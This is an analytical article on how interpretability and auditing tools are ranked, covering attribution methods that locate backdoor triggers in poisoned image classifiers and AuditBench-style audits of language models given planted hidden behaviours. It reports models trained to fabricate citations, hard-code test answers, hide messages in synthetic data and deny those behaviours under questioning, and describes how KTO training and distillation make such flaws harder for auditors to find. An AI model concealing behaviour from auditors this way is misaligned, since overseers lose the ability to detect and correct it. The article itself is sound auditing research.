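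| Mean | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.81 |

Guided Grad-CAM has the highest mean IOU and LIME has the highest mean RR, but neither lead over the other is secure. Guided Grad-CAM leads LIME on IOU by a mean paired difference of 0.105, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.28. LIME leads Guided Grad-CAM on RR by 0.09, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.28.

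The position of the trigger explains much of the uncertainty on IOU. Guided Grad-CAM leads by 0.25 on randomly placed triggers, while LIME leads by 0.04 on corner triggers, although it loses on the smallest ones. If Lin and colleagues had used only corner triggers, LIME would have beaten Guided Grad-CAM on both metrics. Occlusion and feature ablation do worse when the trigger can appear anywhere, and Lin and colleagues think this is because both tools process the image in preset blocks.

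The disagreement between the metrics is clearer than either lead. In all six rows, LIME does better against Guided Grad-CAM on RR than on IOU. The difference between the two comparisons averages 0.195, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.29. (This treats a point of IOU as equal to a point of RR, which is debatable, but the direction is the same in every row.)

### Why a large box can win

RR does not penalize a tool for highlighting too much. If a tool highlighted the whole image every time, restoring the pixels inside its box would bring back the complete original, so the trigger would always disappear and RR would be about as high as it can be. For a 20×20-pixel trigger in a 224×224-pixel image, the same tool's IOU would be 400/50,176, or 0.008. The tool would also get a perfect score on Lin and colleagues' third metric, the share of pixels that still differ from the original after the repair.

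On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst IOU of the seven methods for the small corner trigger (0.16) but the best RR (1.00). Lin and colleagues say that its highlighted region completely covers the trigger. If so, an IOU of 0.16 means that the box was about six times as large as the trigger.

The choice between IOU and RR depends on who the ranking is for. Someone who wants to remove a suspicious area before feeding the image to the network may not mind a large box that also removes some of the background, but someone trying to work out what the trigger looks like needs a tighter one.

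Averaging over the 18 networks with eight triggers makes the conflict plainer:

| Method | Mean IOU | Mean RR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Feature ablation | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Backpropagation | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.68 |

Guided Grad-CAM ranks first on IOU and second to last on RR, and LIME does the reverse. Guided Grad-CAM beats LIME on IOU in 16 of the 18 networks, by an average of 0.19. LIME beats Guided Grad-CAM on RR in all 18, by an average of 0.31. If the networks count as independent, the 95% intervals for these averages are 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.21 to 0.40. Both orders are therefore well supported, and testing more networks of the same kind would make the disagreement between the metrics more certain.

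Two of these rows may be based on very few images. Lin and colleagues drew 100 test images and used only those that the trigger caused the network to misclassify. Every RR is a multiple of 0.25 in one row and of one seventh in another, which suggests that they used only about four images for the first and about seven for the second. Leaving out both rows barely changes the two leads.

Lin and colleagues conclude that no method has the best IOU on every network, but in their abstract they say that only one method, evidently LIME, can uncover the entire trigger region. That claim fits the RR results much better than the IOU results. They also write that LIME often finds exactly the trigger's area, but this can't have been typical, because its IOU averages only 0.39 over all 36 networks.

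The metrics sometimes agree. On the six AlexNet networks with a single backdoor, plain backpropagation ranks first on both, with a mean IOU of 0.59 and a mean RR of 0.87.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Instead of averaging scores, one can rank the tools within each row and average the ranks. This prevents a single large win from dominating the result and works even when the rows use different scales. For IOU on the six VGG-16 rows, the mean ranks are 2.3 for Guided Grad-CAM, 2.7 for guided backpropagation, 3.8 for LIME, 4.1 for feature ablation, 4.2 for backpropagation, 4.5 for occlusion and 6.4 for Grad-CAM. The order is the same as for the mean scores, except that feature ablation and backpropagation tie on mean score.

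The Friedman test checks whether mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If the tools were equally good, each would average close to the middle rank, which is 4 for seven tools. The test adds up the squared distances from the middle and scales the sum:

Q = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × Σ (mean rank − (k + 1)/2)²

Here N is the number of rows and k is the number of tools. The squared distances add up to 10.7, and multiplying by 12 × 6/(7 × 8) gives a Q of about 13.8. If the tools were equally good, Q would average 6 (the degrees of freedom, k − 1) and would reach 13.8 or more about 3% of the time. So there is some evidence that the tools differ.

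This result doesn't show which tools differ. The Nemenyi test answers that by setting a minimum gap between two mean ranks:

gap = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

The constant q adjusts for the number of pairs compared. For seven tools and the usual 5% error rate it is 2.95, so the minimum gap is 3.68. Only two of the 21 pairs differ by that much: Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation are each better than Grad-CAM. The same procedure applied to RR gives Q = 19.5 (p about 0.003) and separates only LIME from Grad-CAM and from occlusion. Neither metric separates LIME from Guided Grad-CAM.

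Even these few results are less certain than they look, because the tests treat the six rows as independent when all of them come from one architecture. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's mean IOU for the same six triggers is 0.45, the third best of the seven. Backpropagation is first on AlexNet and narrowly last on ResNet-50. Tests on VGG-16 alone can't detect such changes between architectures, whatever their p-values.

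On the 12-trigger benchmark for feature synthesis methods, the choice of summary makes little difference to the order. RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE take the first three places by mean score, median score and mean rank. Below them, target CPPN and the adversarial patch method swap places when the median or the mean rank replaces the mean. RFLA-Perturb's lead over RFLA-Gen grows from 0.06 on the mean to about 0.2 on the median, because the median is less affected by its worst results.

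Ranks have their own drawback on this benchmark because they give every trigger the same influence, even where the scores are mostly noise. On the wood grain trigger, several tools' ranks depend on the difference between 0.00 and 0.03. With all 12 triggers, the Friedman statistic is about 10 on eight degrees of freedom (p about 0.27), so the test detects no reliable difference among the nine tools, although some plainly did better than others on patches and objects. Without the four style triggers, the statistic is about 21 and p falls to 0.007. That p-value overstates the evidence, since the reason for dropping the styles comes from the results. Still, a rank test can miss real differences when the ranks on a third of the triggers are close to random.

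### How a third tool can decide between two others

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem with average ranks, citing Benavoli and colleagues (2016). A tool's rank depends on which other tools are in the table, so adding or removing a tool can change how two others compare, even if their scores stay the same.

In the VGG-16 rows, for example, the mean ranks of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM on IOU differ by 3.75, just above the minimum gap of 3.68. Plain backpropagation scored between them in every row. If Lin and colleagues had left it out, Grad-CAM would have moved up one place in each row, and the difference would have shrunk to 2.75, below the minimum gap of 3.08 for six tools. The conclusion that guided backpropagation is better than Grad-CAM therefore depends on including plain backpropagation in the comparison.

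A direct comparison of two tools doesn't have this weakness. Guided backpropagation beats Grad-CAM in all six rows. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all six about 3% of the time. The paired differences average 0.245, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.40, and no third tool can alter them. But seven tools make 21 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if all the tools were equally good, so it is better to choose the important pairs in advance or use a stricter level.

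Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect the problem with elections. If each task in a benchmark is a voter and each model a candidate, a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow applies to any benchmark that combines only rankings. With at least three tasks and three models, and with any pattern of rankings allowed, no method can meet three conditions at once:

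- No single task decides every comparison.
- If all tasks rank one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Average ranks violate the last condition. Average scores satisfy it, because adding a tool doesn't change the other tools' means, but they depend on the scale of each task. Suppose many survey participants answer one trigger's question at random. All the tools' scores for that trigger move closer to chance. The tools may keep the same order on that trigger, but it now has less influence on the mean, which can change the overall ranking.

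Zhang and Hardt compared a benchmark's sensitivity, meaning how badly such irrelevant changes can disturb it, with its diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are effectively random. Across seven score-based and eleven rank-based benchmarks, the more diverse benchmarks tended to be more sensitive. No benchmark had a better trade-off between the two than the straight line from a perfectly uniform benchmark to a random one.

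By Zhang and Hardt's formula, the VGG-16 rows have a diversity of 0.62 on IOU and the 12-trigger benchmark has a diversity of 0.90. Their line may not hold for interpretability tools, because they studied benchmarks for language and vision models, but 0.90 still suggests that any single order may be unstable. Designers need varied triggers to learn how tools perform on triggers in general, but the more the rankings differ between triggers, the more the final order depends on how the designers combine the results.

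Averaging ranks over several metrics can also make the order of two tools depend on which other tools are included. Gordienko and colleagues averaged language models' ranks on accuracy, speed and output length in tests on 57 school and university subjects. In 44 subjects, they found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others. Majority voting among metrics avoids this but can produce a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found such circles in 51 subjects.

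They also looked for conditions that guarantee a consistent order. One is that all the models can be placed on a single line, such as from fast to accurate, so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are from one point on it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. The same check could be made before merging IOU, RR and running time into one ranking of attribution methods. Running time matters because feature ablation took more than 75 seconds to produce a single VGG-16 map.

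### BackX and the settings inside each tool

Capping how much of the image each tool may highlight prevents a tool from winning with an oversized box. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use such a cap in BackX, their benchmark from *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They replace the pixels that a tool scored highest, up to a fixed share of the image, with pixels from the clean image. They can set this share equal to the share that the trigger covers, so that a tool has to find the trigger and little else, or vary it and plot the results as a curve.

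Their main score is the attack success rate after this repair. Lower is better, because a high rate means the backdoor still works. They also report trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that the tool picked, for which higher is better.

A low attack success rate can make a tool look better than it is, because a repair may stop the network giving the target label without bringing back the correct one. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure how far the network's scores for the two labels return to their original values. If the trigger cuts the correct label's score from 10 to 2 and the repair raises it to 6, the repair restores half the loss, (6 − 2)/(10 − 2). They calculate a similar fraction for the target label and combine the two. All nine methods they tested were better at suppressing the target label than at restoring the correct one.

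The nine methods belong to three families. Two methods, including Grad-CAM, build a coarse map from the network's internal activity. Three, including Guided Grad-CAM, rely mainly on gradients at the input. The other four are integration-based (integrated gradients and its variants). Yang and colleagues left out LIME, occlusion and similar methods because they considered them unreliable and slow. BackX therefore can't show whether LIME or Guided Grad-CAM is better, and it has no result for occlusion, the only method that consistently beat an edge detector in Casper and colleagues' test.

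Before ranking the methods, Yang and colleagues varied two settings that papers often leave unstated. One is whether to keep the signs of the scores or take absolute values. If a method gives three pixels the scores 0.5, 0.1 and −0.9, the last pixel is the least important when signs are kept but the most important when absolute values are used. Gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every dataset, while Grad-CAM was hardly affected. The integration-based methods gained less from absolute values on datasets with darker images, probably because darker images are closer to the blank image where the integration path usually starts.

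The other setting is which output to explain. A classifier produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A label's probability can therefore rise because another label's logit has fallen. The coarse-map methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, and the integration-based methods did better with logits. For gradient-based methods, logits gave higher trigger recall, but neither output was consistently better on attack success rate. These differences shrank as the number of labels grew.

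Yang and colleagues then gave each family the settings that suited it. This is reasonable for estimating what a method can do when used well, but someone who runs the same tools with default settings could get a different order. Their paper is also inconsistent about the settings. The main text says the integration-based methods explain logits, while the appendix says they explain probabilities. Their own results show that this choice affects the scores.

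The ranking covers three datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). With a visible trigger blended into the image, the gradient-based and integration-based methods generally beat the coarse-map methods. Gradient-based methods led on CIFAR-10 and integration-based methods on GTSRB. Yang and colleagues say the gradient-based methods tend to get better results, while the integration-based methods are more stable across datasets. They also tried an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, but only on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, because on larger images even a random choice of pixels was enough to disable it. With this trigger, the coarse-map methods came closer to the others.

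BackX's evidence that fine-grained methods locate triggers better than coarse ones is therefore stronger than its evidence for ranking either of the two leading families above the other. A reader choosing between those families would have to know which dataset resembles their own.

### People and CLIP as judges

For feature synthesis methods, the score also depends on who or what evaluates the images. Surveying 1,000 people is expensive, so Casper and colleagues tried replacing them with CLIP, a network that measures how well images and text match. CLIP turns each synthesised image and each of the eight answer options into a list of numbers, measures how similar the image's list is to each option's, and converts the similarities into eight confidences that add up to 1. The tool's score for a trigger is the confidence for the correct option.

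People did better than CLIP and were more consistent, and Casper and colleagues conclude that human trials are the best standard for now. The ranking wouldn't change if CLIP's scores were lower by the same amount for every tool, but the two scoring methods differ in ways that could favour particular tools. People saw all ten of a tool's images together, while for seven of the nine tools CLIP scored each image separately and the researchers averaged the results. If one image shows the trigger clearly and CLIP gives the correct option a confidence of 0.95, but the other nine are useless and get 0.125 each, the average is only 0.21. Most people would probably notice the one good image. CLIP's scores therefore favour a tool that produces ten passable images over a tool that produces one excellent one.

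For the two tools that visualise inner neurons, Casper and colleagues used only the image that CLIP classified most confidently instead of averaging, because each image shows a different neuron. This choice makes sense for these tools, but CLIP's scores therefore don't allow a fair comparison between the inner and target versions of a tool.

CLIP's score is also its confidence in the correct option, while the human score is the share of correct choices. If CLIP gives the correct option 0.4 and every other option less than 0.1, the correct option ranks first, but the tool scores only 0.4. Counting how often CLIP ranks the correct option first would make its scores easier to compare with the survey's.

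### How consistent a metric is from image to image

Researchers who test attribution methods on ordinary networks have no trigger to compare the maps with, and their metrics can disagree even more. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using one small network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. One of their metrics deletes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. With a good method, confidence should fall quickly if the most important pixels are deleted first and slowly if the least important are deleted first.

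The two deletion orders gave opposite rankings. When the least important pixels were deleted first, even the edge detector was among the best, and gradient times input was last. When the most important pixels were deleted first, the winner depended on the colour that replaced them. Gradient times input was best with the average colour, and SHAP was best with random colours.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a metric ranks the methods the same way on different images. They treated each image as a judge and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

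α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the images agree no more than they would by chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value in the tests was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more predictable than the others'.

When alpha is low, the method with the best average may well not be the best for the particular image someone wants explained. The average ranking can still be stable. Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 images, and their mean deletion scores had very narrow confidence intervals, so another 10,000 similar images would probably give much the same averages. They warn that these results come from one network and show only that such metrics can be unreliable. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for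 Image Classification* (2023) builds on their findings and proposes changes to network training that would raise the agreement between images.

Researchers could run the same check on backdoored networks by calculating alpha over the triggered images. This would usefully supplement averages like those in Lin and colleagues' tables, but it wouldn't settle which metric to use. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, LIME beat Guided Grad-CAM on RR in all 18 networks, but a tool that highlighted the entire image would probably have done just as well.

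## Whether the order survives a change in how the flaw was planted

Casper and colleagues planted all 12 of their backdoors by poisoning the training images, so we can't tell from their table whether another method would have changed the order of the tools. AuditBench is more informative because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of its 14 behaviours in four ways.

### Fourteen behaviours and four planting methods

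Only some of the 14 behaviours need a particular situation to appear, as a backdoor needs its trigger. In one, the model invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. In another, it cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. In a third, it hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it classifies its task as generating synthetic data.

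Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and gave it each behaviour by two methods:

- **Example conversations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers saw PRISM-4 behave this way. It never saw a demonstration at this stage, but it showed the behaviour when told that it was PRISM-4.

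Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which a model concealing it presumably wouldn't do. In Sheshadri and colleagues' first published results, models trained on documents admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9%.

The researchers therefore added a second stage of training. They had one language model try to extract confessions from another that was acting as PRISM-4, and rewrote any confession so that it revealed nothing. The weaker form uses only the rewritten conversations and some demonstrations of the behaviour. The stronger form, KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to do. After KTO, the confession rates were about 2% and 1%.

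Two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of discouraging confessions make four groups of 14 models, or 56 in all.

### One investigator, 13 set-ups

In one set-up the investigator has chat alone, and in each of the other 12 it also has one tool.

Four of the tools need no access to the target's internal activity. Prefilling lets the investigator write the first words of the target's reply. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text. The fourth is the collection of Petri transcripts.

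Three more tools are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. Each time one is called, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool runs them all and returns the results.

The last five are white-box tools, which read or alter the target's internal activity. Two of them steer the target by adding a pattern of activity, one meant to make it more honest and the other to make it respond as if it had started to confess. The third is the sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the logit lens, translates the activity in a middle layer into the words it would predict. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a separate language model that describes the activity in ordinary English.

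The researchers told the investigator that the target had a planted flaw and let it write 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it chose its ten guesses.

A commenter who had spoken to Sheshadri and colleagues said on their forum post that chat alone does so well partly because getting one guess in ten right is a fairly low bar, and partly because the training against confessions worked on many behaviours but had no effect on others.

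The three scaffolded tools did best over all 56 models.

| Set-up | Success rate | Lead over chat alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | 22.5 points |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | 17.7 points |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | 16.1 points |
| Chat alone | 35.5% | |

Part of this lead may come from the number of prompts the tools can try. The limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't count the output of tools, so an investigator with a scaffolded tool can get 100 replies from a single short request. With chat alone, it has to write every message itself. Scaffolded chat, in which a second model writes 100 ordinary messages, would control for this, but it isn't among the 13 set-ups, so the results can't show how much of the 22.5 points comes from text completion and how much from trying more prompts.

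### The order within each group

The tools' advantage depends heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions. On models trained with KTO, the tools did worse than chat alone.

The models trained with KTO on conversations were the hardest group. Nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

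Nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone on hard targets, but this is weak evidence that most tools make the investigator worse. All 12 comparisons use the same chat-alone score, so if chat alone happened to do well, every tool would look worse. If all 13 set-ups were equally good, chat alone would be equally likely to finish in any of the 13 places, and it would beat at least nine tools 4 times in 13, or 31% of the time. That figure would be only 7% if each tool had an independent 50% chance of beating chat alone, but the shared score means the comparisons are not independent.

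The other figure is more informative. Each score in this group rests on about 224 runs, so the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about four or five points even if the runs were independent. A true lead of 22.5 points would be very unlikely to produce a measured lead of 2.1 or less. The scaffolded tools' large overall lead must come from the other three groups.

### What the overall average weights

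Each group has 14 of the 56 models, so the overall score gives each planting method a weight of one quarter:

overall lead = ¼ × (lead in group 1 + lead in group 2 + lead in group 3 + lead in group 4)

Sheshadri and colleagues chose those weights when they decided how many models to train by each method. Nobody knows what share of naturally flawed models resembles each group, and the researchers say they don't know which planting methods best match the difficulty of auditing future models.

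Someone who expects real models to be more like the hardest group can give that group more weight. For text completion, the leads in the four groups add up to 4 × 22.5 = 90 points. At most 2.1 points come from the hardest group, so the average lead in the other three is at least (90 − 2.1)/3, or 29.3 points. The same calculation works for the other scaffolded tools. The next table shows the largest lead over chat alone that each tool could have if the hardest group made up a different share of the models and the other three groups split the rest equally.

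| Share from the hardest group | Text completion | User sampling | Prefilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (as published) | 22.5 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 15.7 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The leads shrink quickly, but text completion stays ahead of chat alone under most weightings. Even if it trailed by ten points on the hardest group, it would still lead overall as long as that group made up less than 77% of the models.

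White-box tools, by contrast, beat chat alone in one group and lose to it in others, so which does better on average depends on the mix of models. Suppose, for illustration, that white-box tools trail by three points on the KTO models. In a benchmark containing only the easiest group and KTO models, they would beat chat alone only if the easiest group made up more than 31% of the total (3/9.7).

Text completion's first place among the scaffolded tools may also depend on how many of the models were trained on documents. It leads user sampling by 4.8 points overall, and Sheshadri and colleagues found it particularly effective on those models. If, for example, its lead there is 12 points, it must trail user sampling by 2.4 points on the models trained on conversations for the average to be 4.8. User sampling would then come first in any benchmark where fewer than one model in six was trained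 on documents.

Changing the weights treats the four planting methods as the only ones that matter. If they stand for planting methods in general, the variation between them is also a source of error. Text completion's leads over chat alone vary least if the lead is 2.1 points in the hardest group and 29.3 in each of the other three. Even then, their standard deviation is 13.6 points, so a benchmark with only one planting method could easily misstate the average lead by that much. The standard error of the average is 6.8 points, and with only four groups the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 44. Any variation among the other three groups would widen the interval, and it would soon include zero. The interval is only a rough guide because the four methods aren't a random sample, but it is far wider than one might expect from 896 runs.

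### Why a tool can suit a planting method

Text completion probably does well on models trained on documents because it repeats the task they were trained on. The planting method trained these models on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour. When given the start of a memo or report, the model may continue it with a description of that behaviour. Few naturally occurring flaws are described in 40,000 training documents, so this part of the tool's success may not carry over to them.

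User sampling may benefit from something similar when it produces invented users who claim to work at Anthropic. This is a little surprising for the models trained on conversations, because their training scored only the assistant's replies and so didn't directly teach them to write such users.

It is less obvious why KTO hurts white-box tools. The researchers trained the models to resist prompts and prefills, and tools that read internal activity might be expected to get around that resistance. A commenter on the forum post had thought it very unlikely that this training would harm white-box tools as much as the others, and called the result meaningful evidence against using white-box tools for auditing. Another replied that the result counts more against the best current white-box tools than against the whole class, most of which nobody has tried yet.

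The way the tools were set up may partly explain this. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read the target's activity on the same 50 prompts, which include questions such as what the model hopes nobody will ask. These are close to the questions that the second stage of training taught it to deflect. KTO may therefore have changed the model's activity most on prompts like these, so other prompts might reveal more. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the white-box tools only on models with the weaker training against confessions, so the settings may not have suited KTO models.

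### The same behaviour at the same strength

The planting method can also change how strongly a model shows the planted behaviour, which makes the differences between AuditBench's groups hard to interpret. If training on documents produced stronger behaviours than training on conversations, the document-trained models would be easier to audit for that reason alone. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the strength of the behaviours across planting methods.

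Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did match it in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A model organism is a model with a planted behaviour, and the lottery is the choice of training procedure. They planted three harmless behaviours in OLMo2-1B, a small language model with fully public training data. One version treats eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the third mentions submarines in conversations about the military.

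They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six of these train a finished model further on example conversations, synthetic documents, or pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each kind of data is used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, alters some of the data in OLMo's own DPO stage and reruns that stage, so that the behaviour enters during the model's normal training. This is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

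Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed the behaviour about equally often. On new test prompts, every set of models came within six percentage points of the integrated version except the cake models trained on documents, which showed the behaviour slightly less often. In most cases, an AI investigator that saw only ordinary output could hardly ever identify the behaviour. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left those models out of their main results.

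Scores still varied widely between planting methods with four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens (a variant of the logit lens that works better on early layers). Strength alone therefore can't explain why some planted behaviours are easier to find than others.

The study mostly compares how each tool performs across planting methods, not how the tools perform against each other. The study can't rank the four tools directly because it scores them differently. It scores the activation oracle by its share of correct identifications, steering on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by how much probability they give to relevant words. If a change of planting method made a behaviour harder to detect by the same amount for every tool, the order of the tools wouldn't change.

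But the planting methods don't affect every tool alike. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores in essentially every case for activation oracles and steering, but the logit lens didn't follow this pattern for the model that prefers Italian food. The order of the planting methods also changed from one behaviour to another. These results are evidence that the effect of the planting method, like that of the trigger, depends on the tool.

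Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Earlier work had found that this dilution reliably hides a planted behaviour, so a benchmark designer might have expected the diluted models to be a harder test.

The wording of the training data mattered too. Szablewski and colleagues planted the submarine behaviour again, using conversations written by a language model instead of ones adapted from existing data. The new versions showed the behaviour as often as the old ones but were harder to interpret with every tool they tried. The size of the gap and the order of the training methods both varied.

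Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, most scores hardly moved. But the cake behaviour was generally hard to find with any method, and scores that are all near the bottom have little room to vary. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the other behaviours.

### Making a planted flaw harder to find

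Distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating the output of another, had the largest effect in the study. The researchers used each model with a planted flaw as a teacher for a student built on a different base model. Students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models of the same design.

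The success rate depended on how the teacher was trained. It was 28.9% for students of teachers trained on conversations, 21.7% when the teachers were trained on documents, and 5.6% when they were trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that tools can detect. A student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary-sounding output, so it learns the behaviour without the style.

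If this is right, some tools may score well on existing benchmarks because they detect traces of the planting. Those tools would rank lower on distilled models, while tools that detect the behaviour itself would be less affected. But the researchers ran activation oracles on all the students and the other three tools on only some of them, so the evidence that the order changes is weaker than the evidence that scores fall.

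Models that are harder to interpret aren't necessarily more realistic, either. Integrated DPO is arguably realistic because it resembles a model's normal training. Distillation from a DPO-trained teacher produces models that are at least as hard to interpret and take far fewer resources to make, but their difficulty doesn't show that natural flaws are equally hard to find.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to judge realism separately from difficulty. It describes models with planted behaviours in medical question-answering and measures several properties meant to indicate how realistic each model is. These measures correlated with how easy the models were to audit. The paper recommends DPO over ordinary fine-tuning on examples, advises against mixing in chat data, and suggests averaging the trained model's weights with those of the original. It also warns that the correlation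 doesn't prove that realism affects how easy a model is to audit, and that training for high scores on these measures could produce models that are realistic only by those measures.

If that advice is right, the AuditBench models trained on conversations might be less realistic than they could be, because half of their training conversations were ordinary chat. But the advice is based on models in one medical domain, and Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect of mixing in unrelated data.

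### A second base model

Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt their three sets of models using Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. For the Italian food behaviour, the planting methods ranked in much the same order as on OLMo when tested with activation oracles and steering. The order was substantially different for the cake facts, and the result for submarines was mixed. They advise against assuming that a tool tested on one base model will work as well on another.

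AuditBench can't yet show whether the order of auditing tools survives a change in how the flaw was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Qwen 3 14B models show the behaviours and seldom confess, but give no tool scores for those models, so the order in the table above applies only to Llama 3.3 70B.

Access to the original model can matter as much as the choice of base model. Szablewski and colleagues' main results come from tools that compare the planted model's activity with the original's. On the Italian food model, activation oracles' scores differed greatly between planting methods when they used this comparison, but were about the same without it. The effect of a planting method therefore depends on whether the auditor has an original model to compare against, and many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart.

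### From evidence to a correct guess

An auditing tool can find evidence of a behaviour without helping the investigator identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To study it, they also tested the tools outside an investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output and made ten guesses at once. In another, a different AI judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the investigator's success rate.

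They found three reasons:

- **The investigator underuses the tool.** It typically called user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. With prefilling, it often made the target begin with words it would probably have used anyway.
- **The tool distracts it.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time following these up.
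- **It fails to form the right hypothesis.** For the model that hard-codes test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for hard-coding.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the two kinds of test aren't quite alike. A judge who knows the answer can recognise hints that would mean nothing to anyone else. The sparse autoencoder's output also came from one prompt in the tests without an investigation and from 50 in the full tests.

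Even so, the gap is a reason to expect the order to depend on the investigator. Consider two hypothetical tools. The first finds useful evidence on 80% of models, but the investigator uses it successfully only 30% of the time, for a success rate of 24%. The second finds useful evidence on 50% of models, and the investigator uses it successfully 60% of the time, for a success rate of 30%. If a better investigator used the evidence from both tools successfully 90% of the time, the rates would be 72% and 45%, and the first tool would rank higher.

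Instructions can have a similar effect. In the first edition of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues asked the investigator to try every tool it had. In the corrected edition, they told it to use tools strategically and not to spend turns on a tool just because it was available, which may be one reason it so often ignored the plain text completion tool. They also retrained half the models between the two editions, so any change in the scores could come from the models or the instructions. Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion did best in both editions. In the first, their success rates were above 50%, against about 37% for chat alone.

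The white-box tools might not do better with a more capable investigator. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes internal activity to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, and asked it to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

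Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't use AuditBench's models. They also excluded tools that alter the target or send it new prompts, so their results don't cover the scaffolded tools. A stronger investigator might write varied prompts without help, which would shrink the scaffolded tools' lead over chat alone. Rerunning AuditBench's 13 set-ups with a stronger investigator but the same models and instructions would test this directly.

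## Whether planted flaws predict success on natural ones

More triggers, more networks and a better metric would make a ranking more precise but wouldn't show that it holds for natural flaws. Casper and colleagues warn that finding planted backdoors may be much easier than debugging a real network, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the target label.

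Easier flaws don't spoil a ranking by themselves. If every tool found natural flaws 20 percentage points less often than planted ones, the order would stay the same. The trouble starts when planting helps some tools more than others. Suppose a tool's success rate on planted flaws is b + t, where b is how often it would find the same flaws if they had arisen naturally and t is the extra success it owes to the planting. Tool A's lead over tool B is then

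(b for A − b for B) + (t for A − t for B)

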